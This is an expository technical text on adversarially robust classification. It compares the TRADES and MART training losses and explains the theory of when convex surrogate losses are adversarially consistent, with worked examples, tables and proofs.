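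Zhang and colleagues bounded each part with a calibrated loss φ. For the ordinary error they used the result of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in which a function ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate risk into the largest excess error compatible with it. For the boundary error, consider the product f(x)·f(x′), where x′ is a point within the budget. The product is zero or negative if the boundary lies between the two points. If φ is decreasing and φ(0) is at least 1, then φ of the product is also at least 1 there. Everywhere else φ is at least 0, so the largest value of φ within the budget is never less than the boundary error at that input. Dividing the product by a positive constant λ doesn't change its sign, which gives the theorem:

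R_ε(f) − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R_φ*) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

Here R* is the lowest possible ordinary error and R_φ* is the lowest possible surrogate risk. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, in that some distribution and classifier come arbitrarily close to it. But the bound compares adversarial risk with R*, not with the lowest possible adversarial risk. In the stripes example R* is 0, so the right-hand side is at least 1/2 for every classifier. The theorem therefore does not prove that minimising the right-hand side leads to an adversarial Bayes classifier.

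They checked the bound on a network that separated the digits 1 and 3, using the hinge loss and a budget of 0.1. With λ = 2, the network's measured adversarial risk was 0.57%. The bound was 0.67 percentage points higher, at 1.24%, which is more than twice the measured risk. They described such gaps as very small, which is true in absolute terms.

### Where the proof stops

The theorem covers the inequality above but not the loss that people train with. Zhang and colleagues first dropped ψ⁻¹ and minimised the sum of R_φ(f) and the second term, relying on λ to compensate. Dropping ψ⁻¹ changes nothing for the hinge loss, because there ψ⁻¹ is the identity. For the logistic loss, where a small excess surrogate risk can accompany a much larger excess error, the theorem no longer applies to the sum.

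They then extended the loss to many classes, where there is no single score to multiply, by comparing the network's outputs at x and x′. They presented this step openly as a heuristic. In the form now in general use, the loss for one input is

−ln p_y(x) + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where β replaces 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.

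The KL term alone does not bound the boundary error. With two classes, a perturbation that lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction, so the input counts fully towards the boundary error, but the divergence is only 0.0008. The whole loss does give a cruder guarantee, because it includes the first term. With β = 6, it is at least about 0.62 at any input that has an adversarial example, provided the search finds the true maximum. A very low average loss would therefore imply a low adversarial risk.

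The TRADES algorithm differs from adversarial training mainly in that its attack uses PGD to maximise the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. PGD starts from x plus a little random noise because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x. The divergence doesn't involve the label, so researchers can also apply this term to unlabelled images.

### The trade-off weight

A larger β puts more weight on keeping the prediction stable and less on getting clean images right. Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with two values of β and tested it at a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255:

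| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% | not given |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points. In a smaller network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%, with most of the gain below β = 1. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. *SORA* (2026) still uses β = 6 when it trains TRADES as a baseline.

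TRADES scores almost ten points higher than adversarial training in the table, but the experiments differed in more than the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* cites a finding that adversarial training, if stopped early, can match the gains of nearly all later methods, including TRADES. It also found that published implementations differed in weight decay (a penalty on large weights), in how they started PGD and in how they handled batch normalisation during the attack. In the MART experiments, which trained both methods on the same wide architecture, the gap under 20-step PGD was 3.7 points at each method's best checkpoint, although β was set to 4. This gap is probably a better guide to the effect of the loss.

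### MART: inputs that are already wrong

Adversarial training attacks every training image, including those the network misclassifies without an attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether these images need different treatment. They adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then took the 13% it got wrong and an equal-sized sample of those it got right, and retrained the network several times, changing how they treated one group or the other.

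Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced the final robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified sample unperturbed reduced it only slightly. A weak one-step attack worked about as well as PGD on the misclassified images but reduced robustness somewhat when used on the correctly classified sample. Adding a KL term like the one in TRADES helped for both groups, but more for the misclassified images. Wang and colleagues concluded that misclassified images need a different loss more than they need a stronger attack.

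MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) starts from an objective written with zero-one losses. An input adds 1 to the loss if the network misclassifies its perturbed version x̂, and another 1 if the network misclassifies the clean version x and also gives x and x̂ different labels. When the network can't yet classify an input correctly, the second term still rewards it for giving x and x̂ the same label, which may be easier than finding the correct one.

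None of this has a useful gradient, so they replaced each part with something smooth:

[ −ln p_y(x̂) − ln(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x̂)) ] + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)) · (1 − p_y(x)).

The bracket is the boosted cross-entropy. Its first part is the ordinary cross-entropy, and its second part grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. If the correct class has probability 0.4 at x̂ and two other classes have 0.3 each, the prediction is right and the bracket is 1.27. If a single other class has 0.6 instead, the prediction is wrong and the bracket is 1.83. The ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is a soft version of "the network misclassifies x", near 1 when the correct class has a low probability and near 0 when it has a high one. To find x̂, MART uses PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy, as adversarial training does. Maximising the divergence instead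 brought no benefit.

Wang and colleagues chose these replacements because they were plausible and worked in experiments, but offered no theorem like the one behind TRADES. Removing the divergence or the factor 1 − p_y(x), or going back to ordinary cross-entropy, made the network less robust. Their main comparison on CIFAR-10 used a ResNet-18, a budget of 8/255 and β = 5 for MART. The CW attack runs PGD on a margin-based loss introduced by Carlini and Wagner.

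| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.44% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
| TRADES, β = 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

On the wide network, MART's lead over TRADES under PGD shrank to 2.2 points when Wang and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each training run. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images, MART reached 65.0% accuracy under PGD and a method based on the TRADES loss reached 63.1%, although the TRADES-based network was 3.4 points more accurate on clean images. Both gained more from the extra data than from any change of loss. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no gradients, and it did no better than PGD. They did not use AutoAttack, which often finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, so the size of MART's advantage under a stronger attack remained unknown.

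### The three losses on the same inputs

With two classes, the three losses depend only on the probability of the correct class at the clean and perturbed inputs. MART's boosted cross-entropy is then twice the ordinary cross-entropy, because the only other class has all the remaining probability. The table compares three inputs, assuming that all the attacks produce the same perturbed input, with β = 6 for TRADES and β = 5 for MART.

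| Input | Correct class, clean | Correct class, perturbed | Adversarial zero-one loss | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right even under attack | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Right until attacked | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.92 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| Wrong from the start | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.54 | 3.53 |

Adversarial training and MART give the largest loss to the input that is wrong from the start. TRADES gives that input only slightly more loss than the one that withstands the attack, because its second term, the divergence, measures how far the attack moves the prediction, and a prediction that is already wrong has less far to move. MART multiplies the divergence by 3 for the input that is wrong from the start and by 0.5 for the one that withstands the attack, whereas TRADES multiplies it by 6 for both.

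The same change in the network can also affect the three losses differently. Suppose training lowers the clean probability of the second input from 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves the perturbed one at 0.4. The attack still succeeds, and the adversarial training loss stays at 0.92. The MART loss falls slightly, from 2.17 to 1.99, while the TRADES loss falls by more than half, from 2.23 to 1.00. A lower TRADES loss can therefore come from lower confidence on clean images as well as from better resistance to attack.

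### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Most later losses adjust one of these terms. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes one line of methods that, like MART, gives some training inputs more weight than others, and another that uses an ordinarily trained network to keep margins from growing too large. Much of the other progress it lists came without changing the loss, from better training settings, small perturbations of the weights and stronger data augmentation.

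One recent reweighting came from an AI system. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes a loss written by an agent running the model Qwen 3.6 Plus:

−ln p_y(x) + w·(−ln p_y(x′)) + 6w·KL, with w = 1 − p_y(x′).

This loss adds a cross-entropy term at the perturbed input to TRADES, and multiplies both that term and the divergence by w. Unlike MART's weight, which depends on the clean prediction, w depends on the perturbed one, so an input that is secure under attack has little influence on training. If the divergence is taken in the same direction as in TRADES, the three inputs in the table have losses of about 0.85, 1.98 and 2.71. The input that is misclassified even without a perturbation again has the largest loss, which corrects the ordering under TRADES. The ordering alone does not make a network more robust, and the loss needs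 testing under AutoAttack because its inner search is still PGD.

Other researchers have changed the perturbations. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the perturbations larger or smaller for training images near the decision boundary has very little effect on robustness. This fits the 2020 finding that a weak attack is enough for misclassified images, many of which presumably lie near the boundary too. If so, training could use smaller perturbations on such images, which might preserve some clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) made the attack maximise the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the true class's, instead of the cross-entropy, and reported robustness comparable to standard adversarial training.

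*Generalist++* (2025), which uses meta-learning to soften the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, tests with AutoAttack under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Two of its choices affect how to read its results. It runs TRADES with β = 1, which favours clean accuracy and was 7.5 points less robust than β = 6 in the original experiments. It also defines "union robustness" as the average of the two AutoAttack accuracies. If a network's accuracy is 50% under one budget and 60% under the other, this average is 55%, but the network can classify at most 50% of the images correctly under both attacks.

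None of the variants has displaced the older losses. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found no consensus on whether to use adversarial training or TRADES when adapting a pre-trained network to a new task. It compared the two losses with the same attack, budget and data augmentation, removing several differences that had made the original results hard to compare.

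## Does minimising a convex loss under attack minimise adversarial error?

With two classes, adversarial training minimises the average worst-case logistic loss. If the attack always found the true maximum, the optimiser never got stuck and the network could represent any function, training would bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum. The adversarial risk could still be twice its minimum on some data distributions.

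The supremum-based surrogate has average R_φ,ε(f) = E[φ_ε(f; x, y)]. A loss φ is adversarially consistent for a given distribution if every sequence of classifiers that drives R_φ,ε to its minimum also drives the adversarial risk R_ε to its minimum. It is simply called adversarially consistent if this holds for every distribution. The classifiers may be any measurable functions, so a failure of consistency comes from the loss, not from the limits of a particular network. The theory applies to losses that are continuous, never increase with the margin and approach zero for large margins, which includes all the surrogates tabulated earlier.

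### A ball where both labels are equally likely

Meunier and colleagues found the original counterexample, and Frank and Niles-Weed adapted it into a simple form. The inputs are spread uniformly over a ball of radius R, and at every input the two labels are equally likely. The budget is ε = 2R, so the adversary can move any input to any other point in the ball. The classifier fₙ gives a score of 1/n at the exact centre and −1/n everywhere else. For a convex loss φ:

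1. The lowest possible surrogate risk is φ(0). Even without an attack, an input with score α has an expected loss of (φ(α) + φ(−α))/2, and convexity makes this at least φ(0). A classifier that scores 0 everywhere attains φ(0) under attack too, because moving an input does not change its score.
2. The surrogate risk of fₙ is φ(−1/n). If the label is +1, the adversary moves the input away from the centre, where the margin is −1/n. If the label is −1, it moves the input to the centre, where the score is 1/n and the margin is again −1/n.
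3. As n grows, φ(−1/n) approaches φ(0). The sequence f₁, f₂, … therefore drives the surrogate risk to its minimum.
4. The adversarial risk of fₙ is 1 for every n, since the moves in step 2 always produce a wrong label. A classifier that predicts the same label everywhere has an adversarial risk of 1/2, and nothing can do better when the labels are coin flips.

The table gives the figures for the logistic loss.

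| Classifier | Surrogate risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 everywhere | 0.8133 | 1/2 |
| f₁₀ | 0.7444 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀ | 0.6982 | 1 |
| f₁₀₀₀ | 0.6936 | 1 |
| Score 0 everywhere | 0.6931 | 1/2 |

Without an adversary, fₙ would be as good as any other classifier, with an error rate of 1/2. The centre would not matter because a random input has no chance of landing exactly there. But an adversary with a budget of R can move every input to the centre, since no point in the ball is further than R from it.

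The original example from Meunier and colleagues has a single input, which takes each label with probability 1/2. The classifier scores that input −1/n and every other point 1/n. This works for any positive budget because the adversary only has to choose between leaving the input in place and moving it slightly. Because the example involves a single input, it shows that convex losses are not calibrated in the adversarial setting. Calibration is necessary for consistency, so they are not adversarially consistent either.

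### Why scores near zero cause the failure

The logistic loss is 0.688 at a margin of 0.01 and 0.698 at a margin of −0.01, while the zero-one loss jumps from 0 to 1 between them. Therefore, if all the scores in a region are close to zero, the adversary can change the predicted label while barely increasing the surrogate loss.

This matters only where the odds are even or nearly even. Where +1 has probability 0.8, a score of zero gives an expected logistic loss 0.19 above the minimum, as calculated earlier, so a sequence that approaches the minimum must eventually move away from zero there. Where the odds are even, zero is the best score. Ordinary classification theory can ignore such inputs because either prediction is wrong half the time. With an adversary, predicting the same class everywhere within the attack budget still gives an error of 1/2, but if both predictions occur within the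 budget, the error is 1.

The ball example uses convexity only in step 1, to show that no score does better than zero at even odds:

(φ(α) + φ(−α))/2 ≥ φ(0) for every α.

A convex loss always satisfies this inequality, because 0 is the midpoint of α and −α. Every convex function of the margin therefore fails, including the hinge, logistic and exponential losses.

The ordinary sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), is not convex but satisfies the same condition. Its values at m and −m add to 1, as 0.88 and 0.12 do at margins of −2 and 2. When both labels are equally likely, the expected loss is therefore 1/2 at every score, so a score of zero minimises it. In the ball example, the surrogate risk of fₙ is 1/(1 + e^(−1/n)), which approaches the minimum of 1/2 while the adversarial risk stays at 1. Meunier and colleagues proved that the same happens for any loss that is a constant plus an odd function ψ,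 meaning ψ(−m) = −ψ(m). This includes the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 between two opposite margins.

Levelling off for badly wrong answers is therefore not enough to make a loss adversarially consistent. When both classes are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a strictly lower expected loss than a score of zero. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that losses meeting this condition are adversarially consistent. Restricting the classifiers to linear models or neural networks does not make the convex losses or the sigmoid consistent, according to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025).

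### When the classes are far enough apart

A loss that fails on some distributions may still work on the one of interest. Meunier and colleagues proved that if classifiers can achieve an adversarial risk of zero, or arbitrarily close to zero, on a distribution, then every margin loss that is calibrated without an adversary is adversarially consistent for that distribution. This result covers convex losses such as the logistic loss, as well as the ordinary sigmoid loss, which is not convex.

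A short proof by Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, also gives a rate. It uses the earlier bound for adversarial training, with φ(0) in place of ln 2:

R_ε(f) ≤ R_φ,ε(f)/φ(0).

In the ball example this bound is true but useless, because the surrogate risk is always at least φ(0), so the bound is at least 1. In the separable case, the surrogate risk can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the scores of a classifier that no attack defeats with +a and −a gives a worst-case loss of φ(a), which tends to zero as a grows. Minimising the surrogate risk therefore drives the adversarial risk to zero as well. A logistic surrogate risk of 0.05 guarantees that the adversarial risk is at most 7.2%, but a surrogate risk of 0.5 guarantees only that it is at most 72%.

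Zero adversarial risk is achievable whenever inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, because the adversary then cannot move two of them to the same point. If the images in a finite training set meet this condition, the logistic loss is adversarially consistent on that set. A network that still makes many errors on attacked training images therefore has not reached the minimum of the loss under attack, and the errors are not due to inconsistency of the loss.

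Excess surrogate risk can bound excess adversarial risk even when the labels are uncertain. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly over two intervals, from −1 − δ to −δ and from δ to 1 + δ. The label +1 has probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right. For any budget up to δ, the best classifier predicts −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and its adversarial risk is 1/4. Frank's theorem for cases like this implies that, with the logistic loss, the excess adversarial risk is at most about 20 times the excess surrogate risk. If only 1% of the labels were wrong, the factor would be about 4. The gap between the intervals is essential, as a later example with the same label probabilities but no gap shows.

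### When the best classifier is essentially unique

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a more general condition. It assumes that the inputs have a probability density, so no single point or thin surface has positive probability. Then a convex loss that is consistent without an adversary is adversarially consistent for a distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The theorem also covers the ordinary sigmoid loss.

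We can describe a classifier by the set of points it labels +1. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers, A₁ and A₂, are equivalent up to degeneracy if every labelling of the points where they disagree, combined with their shared labels elsewhere, gives another adversarial Bayes classifier. In symbols, every set A with A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊂ A ⊂ A₁ ∪ A₂ must also have the lowest possible adversarial risk. Uniqueness up to degeneracy means that every pair of optimal classifiers is equivalent in this sense.

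This allows for harmless differences. Frank (2024) gives an example on a line in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*. Inputs labelled −1 make up 10% of the data and lie evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The other 90% are labelled +1 and lie evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. With a budget of 0.2, predicting +1 everywhere is optimal and gives an adversarial risk of 10%. Predicting −1 at some or all of the points between −0.05 and 0.05 doesn't change the risk, because the adversary can still move every input labelled −1 to a point where the prediction is +1, and the inputs labelled +1 are too far away to be moved to the points where the prediction changed. The many optimal classifiers are therefore all equivalent up to degeneracy, so a convex loss is adversarially consistent here.

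In the ball example, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere are both optimal. These two classifiers disagree at every point, so they would be equivalent only if every classifier were optimal. The classifier that predicts +1 only at the centre is not optimal, so the two are not equivalent and uniqueness fails.

### Two overlapping Gaussian classes

Suppose two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of −1 and +1. Without an adversary, the best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and has an error rate of 15.9%. An adversary with budget ε moves each input by ε in the direction of the other class, which shifts the means to −1 + ε and 1 − ε. The adversarial risk of this classifier is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable is below ε − 1, which is 30.9% for ε = 0.5 and 50% for ε = 1.

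A constant prediction has a risk of 50% at every budget ε. Frank showed that for ε below 1, the boundary at 0 gives the only adversarial Bayes classifier, up to degeneracy. Above 1, the two constant predictions are optimal, and at exactly 1, all three classifiers tie. A convex loss is therefore adversarially consistent for this distribution if and only if ε is less than 1, which is half the distance between the means.

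With a budget of 1.5, the adversary could move every input labelled −1 up by 1 and every input labelled +1 down by 1. Both classes would then have the same distribution, centred at 0, and both labels would be equally likely at every point. The surrogate risk of any classifier is therefore at least φ(0). A classifier that scores 1/n at every whole number and −1/n everywhere else has a surrogate risk of φ(−1/n), because the adversary can move any input to a whole number or away from one. As n grows, this surrogate risk approaches the minimum, but the adversarial risk remains 1.

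The general proof uses the same idea. An attack changes the distributions of the two classes by moving each input at most ε. Frank proved that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack makes the two classes equally likely only on a set of probability zero. With ε = 0.5, the optimal attack on the Gaussians moves the means to −0.5 and 0.5, and the classes are equally likely only at 0.

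Where the odds after the attack are uneven and the surrogate risk is near its minimum, the score at the attacked point must be clearly on the side of the likelier label, and the worst loss within the budget must be almost equal to the loss at that point. For an input with the likelier label, that loss is clearly below φ(0), so no point within the budget can have a score of the wrong sign. Where the odds are even, the scores can shrink towards zero with any pattern of signs, and neither condition rules out an adversarial error.

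The proof also implies that, as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the adversarial risk can exceed its lowest possible value by at most half the probability that an attacked point is equally likely to belong to either class. In the ball example this probability is 1 and the excess is 1/2, the largest the bound allows.

### How typical are the failing distributions?

Frank calls the ball example atypical, and in the 2025 paper describes failures of convex losses as "rather atypical". The evidence is a set of one-dimensional distributions for which Frank worked out every adversarial Bayes classifier:

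| Distribution | Budgets at which convex losses fail |
|---|---|
| Two equally common Gaussians, same variance, different means | Half the distance between the means, and above |
| Two equally common Gaussians, same mean, different variances | None |
| Densities (1 + x)/6 for label −1 and (1 − x)/3 for label +1, from −1 to 1 | Only √(3/2) − 1, about 0.22 |
| Inputs uniform from −1 to 1, with the probability of +1 jumping from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0 | Every positive budget |

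In the third row, label +1 accounts for two thirds of the data. Predicting +1 everywhere has an adversarial risk of 1/3. The best classifier with a boundary predicts +1 to the left of (1 + ε)/3 and has a risk of (2/9)(1 + ε)². The two risks are equal at only one budget, which is unlikely to be chosen by chance. Frank observes that uniqueness often fails at only a few budgets when one class is more common, but has no general explanation.

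The last row has the same label probabilities as the earlier example with two intervals, but no gap between them. For budgets up to 1/3, a boundary anywhere from −ε to ε gives the same adversarial risk, (1 + 3ε)/4, because as the boundary moves right, the adversary gains as many inputs labelled +1 as it loses inputs labelled −1. A sequence can therefore drive a convex surrogate risk to its minimum with tiny positive scores on the left half of this strip and tiny negative scores on the right half, even though these signs are wrong. Its adversarial risk is then (1 + 6ε)/4, which for ε = 0.1 is 40%, compared with the lowest possible 32.5%. The failure occurs at every budget, but it is milder than in the ball because it affects only the inputs near the jump.

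*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) suggests that failures at small budgets usually stay near the boundary. The result requires that the two class densities are continuous and that their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the ordinary Bayes classifier's boundary, which excludes both the ball and the jump. Within any bounded region, every adversarial Bayes classifier then lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth enough. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers can therefore disagree only in a thin strip when ε is small.

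How small ε must be depends on the constant, which in the smooth case grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, the number of inputs times the budget is about 96. The bound therefore doesn't restrict the classifier unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

A loss can also be adversarially consistent and still give little protection at any surrogate risk that training could reach, so exact failure is a narrow test. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.99, the logistic loss is consistent and the lowest adversarial risk is 49.6%. But the classifier that scores 1/10,000 at whole numbers and −1/10,000 elsewhere has a surrogate risk only about 0.0001 above the minimum, and an attack can make it misclassify every input. With ε = 0.5, any classifier with 100% adversarial risk would have a surrogate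 risk at least 0.11 above the minimum. Frank's bound for convex losses likewise weakens as ε approaches half the distance between the means, and fails when ε reaches that value. Distributions on which consistency nearly fails must be more common than those on which it fails exactly, and the difference may not matter for a real training run.

Nobody knows whether the distribution of photographs has an adversarial Bayes classifier that is unique up to degeneracy. Frank's method for finding every adversarial Bayes classifier works only for one-dimensional data, and Frank lists a general method for higher dimensions and any extension to more than two classes as open problems. Frank also hopes that smooth densities with a unique Bayes classifier always have an adversarial Bayes classifier that is unique up to degeneracy when the attack budget is small enough, but this is unproven.

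## Which losses are guaranteed to work for every data distribution?

Convex losses can fail because, where both labels are equally likely, no score has a lower expected loss than zero. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that nothing else can go wrong. Let φ be a continuous function of the margin that is never negative, never increases and approaches zero for large margins. Then φ is adversarially consistent if and only if

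inf over α of [φ(α) + φ(−α)]/2 < φ(0),

where "inf" means the lowest value that the expression takes or approaches. The left side is the lowest expected loss at an input with even odds, and the right side is the loss of a score of zero. The theorem covers two classes, every data distribution, every norm and every positive budget, provided that the classifier may be any measurable function.

| Loss | Lowest expected loss at even odds | φ(0) | Adversarially consistent |
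|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1, 1/(1 + e^(m−1)) | 0.5 | 0.731 | Yes |
| ρ-margin, min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ)) | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

The ρ-margin loss is 1 for every wrong prediction, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there. At a score of ρ, the two terms in the condition are 0 and 1, which average 1/2. For the shifted sigmoid, the average approaches 1/2 without reaching it. At a score of 5, its two terms are 0.018 and 0.998, which average 0.508. Shifting the curve to the right leaves the left side of the condition at 1/2 and raises φ(0), because a barely correct answer now has almost as large a loss as a barely wrong one.

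Meunier and colleagues proposed the shifted sigmoid as one of a family of "shifted odd" losses. They proved that these losses are calibrated in the adversarial setting and conjectured that they are also consistent, which the theorem confirms. Frank later gave a matching criterion for ordinary classification, where a loss is consistent exactly when, for every probability of +1 other than 1/2, some score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. With an adversary, this must also hold at 1/2.

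Two earlier papers made incorrect claims. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, originally stated that calibration always implies consistency, but withdrew the statement after other researchers found a counterexample. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, concluded that any loss that is consistent without an adversary stays consistent with one if the inputs have a probability density. The ball example, whose inputs have a density, contradicts this. Their preprint compared the minimisers of the two risks, but in the ball example a score of zero everywhere minimises both. Consistency fails only along sequences that approach this classifier, so the later proof works with sequences.

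### Letting the adversary move first

In adversarial training, the adversary responds to a given classifier. The proof of the theorem uses a dual problem in which the adversary commits to an attack first. Let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of the inputs labelled +1 and −1, each weighted by how common the label is. The adversary turns them into new distributions P₁′ and P₀′ by moving each piece of probability a distance of at most ε. (Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another, expresses this limit as a Wasserstein-∞ distance of at most ε.)

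Once the adversary has moved the points, the classifier faces an ordinary classification problem. If η′ is the probability of the label +1 at a point after the moves, the lowest expected surrogate loss there is C*(η′), the minimum over α of η′·φ(α) + (1 − η′)·φ(−α). The adversary chooses the moves that maximize the average of C*(η′).

This maximum cannot exceed the lowest surrogate risk under attack, because a classifier's worst-case loss is at least its loss against any one attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, proved that the two are equal and that some attack attains the maximum. The adversary therefore does just as well if it has to choose its attack before the classifier is chosen. Pydi and Jog proved the same for the zero-one loss in 2021, for inputs with a density.

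The earlier example with two inputs illustrates this. A is at 0 and has the label +1 with probability 0.6. B is at 1 and has the label −1 with probability 0.9. The inputs are equally likely, so the label +1 has a total probability of 0.35. With a budget of 0.6, the adversary can move both inputs to 0.5, where the best a classifier can do is predict −1 and be wrong 35% of the time. This matches the lowest adversarial risk in the earlier table. For the logistic loss, the lowest possible risk under the same attack is C*(0.35) = 0.647, and a classifier that scores −0.62 everywhere has that risk.

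The usual duality theorem needs a convex objective, but the surrogate risk is not convex when φ is not. Frank and Niles-Weed replaced φ(f) and φ(−f) with two separate functions whose weighted average only has to be at least C*(η) for every η. This relaxed problem is convex, and they showed that the relaxation does not lower the minimum.

They also proved that an optimal attack is a best response to every classifier that minimises the surrogate risk, and that there is a single attack that is optimal for every loss φ. They suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the attack depends on the data and not on the network. This explanation fits networks whose surrogate risk under attack is close to the minimum, but Szegedy and colleagues first saw transfer between ordinarily trained networks, whose risk is far above it. There is also no known general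 method for computing these optimal attacks.

### Keeping scores away from zero

Fix an optimal attack. By duality, the excess surrogate risk of any classifier f is the sum of two parts, neither of which can be negative:

1. The excess ordinary surrogate risk of f on the attacked data.
2. The average amount by which the worst loss within the budget exceeds the loss at the point where the attack put the input.

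If the surrogate risk of a sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum, both parts go to zero. Frank and Niles-Weed showed that if the same two parts also go to zero for the zero-one loss, the adversarial risk approaches its minimum too. The first part does go to zero for the zero-one loss, because a loss that meets the condition is consistent without an adversary.

The second is harder because the zero-one loss jumps at a score of zero, and this is where the proof needs the condition. Whatever the probability of +1, a score near zero has an expected loss of about φ(0), while the best score has an expected loss of at most C*(1/2), which is below φ(0) by the condition. Scores near zero therefore always exceed the minimum expected loss by a fixed margin, so a sequence that approaches the minimum must have scores away from zero at nearly all attacked points.

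For the ρ-margin loss, any score between −ρ/2 and ρ/2 gives a loss at least 1/4 higher than the best score does. If the attack moves an input labelled +1 to a point with a score above ρ/2, the loss there is below 1/2. If the classifier gave a negative score to any other point within the budget, the worst loss would be 1, and this input would add more than 1/2 to the second part. Since the second part shrinks to zero, such inputs become rare. So when the optimal attack fails on an input, every other perturbation almost always fails too.

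The argument fails for the logistic loss because, when both classes are equally likely, the expected loss at a score of 0.01 is only about 0.00001 higher than at the best score.

### A direct bound for the ρ-margin loss

Consistency says what happens in the limit, but training always stops short of it. For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed proved a bound that holds at every stage:

R_ε(f) − R_ε* ≤ R_φ,ε(f) − R_φ,ε*,

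where the asterisks mark the lowest possible values. A classifier whose surrogate risk is within 0.01 of the minimum has an adversarial risk within one percentage point of the minimum, whatever the data and the budget.

The proof is short. The ρ-margin loss is never below the zero-one loss, so R_ε(f) ≤ R_φ,ε(f) for every classifier. The two minima are also equal. To see this, take any classifier and replace its positive scores with ρ and its other scores with −ρ. Its predictions do not change, and its worst-case ρ-margin loss is now 0 if every point within the budget is right and 1 if any is wrong, which is the adversarial zero-one loss. The lowest surrogate risk therefore cannot be above the lowest adversarial risk, and by the first step it cannot be below it. Subtracting the common minimum from both sides of the first inequality gives the bound. (Frank and Niles-Weed get the equality from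 duality instead, since C*(η) is the smaller of η and 1 − η for both losses.)

The constant cannot be improved. In the ball example, an attack gives every input a negative margin under the classifier fₙ, so the ρ-margin risk and adversarial risk of fₙ are both 1, while the minimum of each is 1/2. The sequence f₁, f₂, … therefore does not approach the minimum ρ-margin risk, so it is no longer a counterexample under the ρ-margin loss.

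### Rates for other losses

Frank extended the bound to other losses in 2025. The result uses Massart's noise condition, which says that the probability of +1 is never within some distance a of 1/2. With a = 1/4, for example, each input has one label with a probability of at least 3/4. If some optimal attack leaves data that satisfy the condition, and C*(1/2 − a) is below φ(0), then

R_ε(f) − R_ε* ≤ K·(R_φ,ε(f) − R_φ,ε*), where K = 2.62/(φ(0) − C*(1/2 − a)).

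The number 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2. An adversarially consistent loss has a linear bound for every distribution, because it satisfies the requirement even when a = 0, which places no restriction on the data. For the sigmoid shifted by 1, K is about 11. A convex loss satisfies the requirement only when a is positive. For the logistic loss, K was about 20 in the earlier example with two separated intervals, where a is 1/4, and K grows without limit as a approaches zero.

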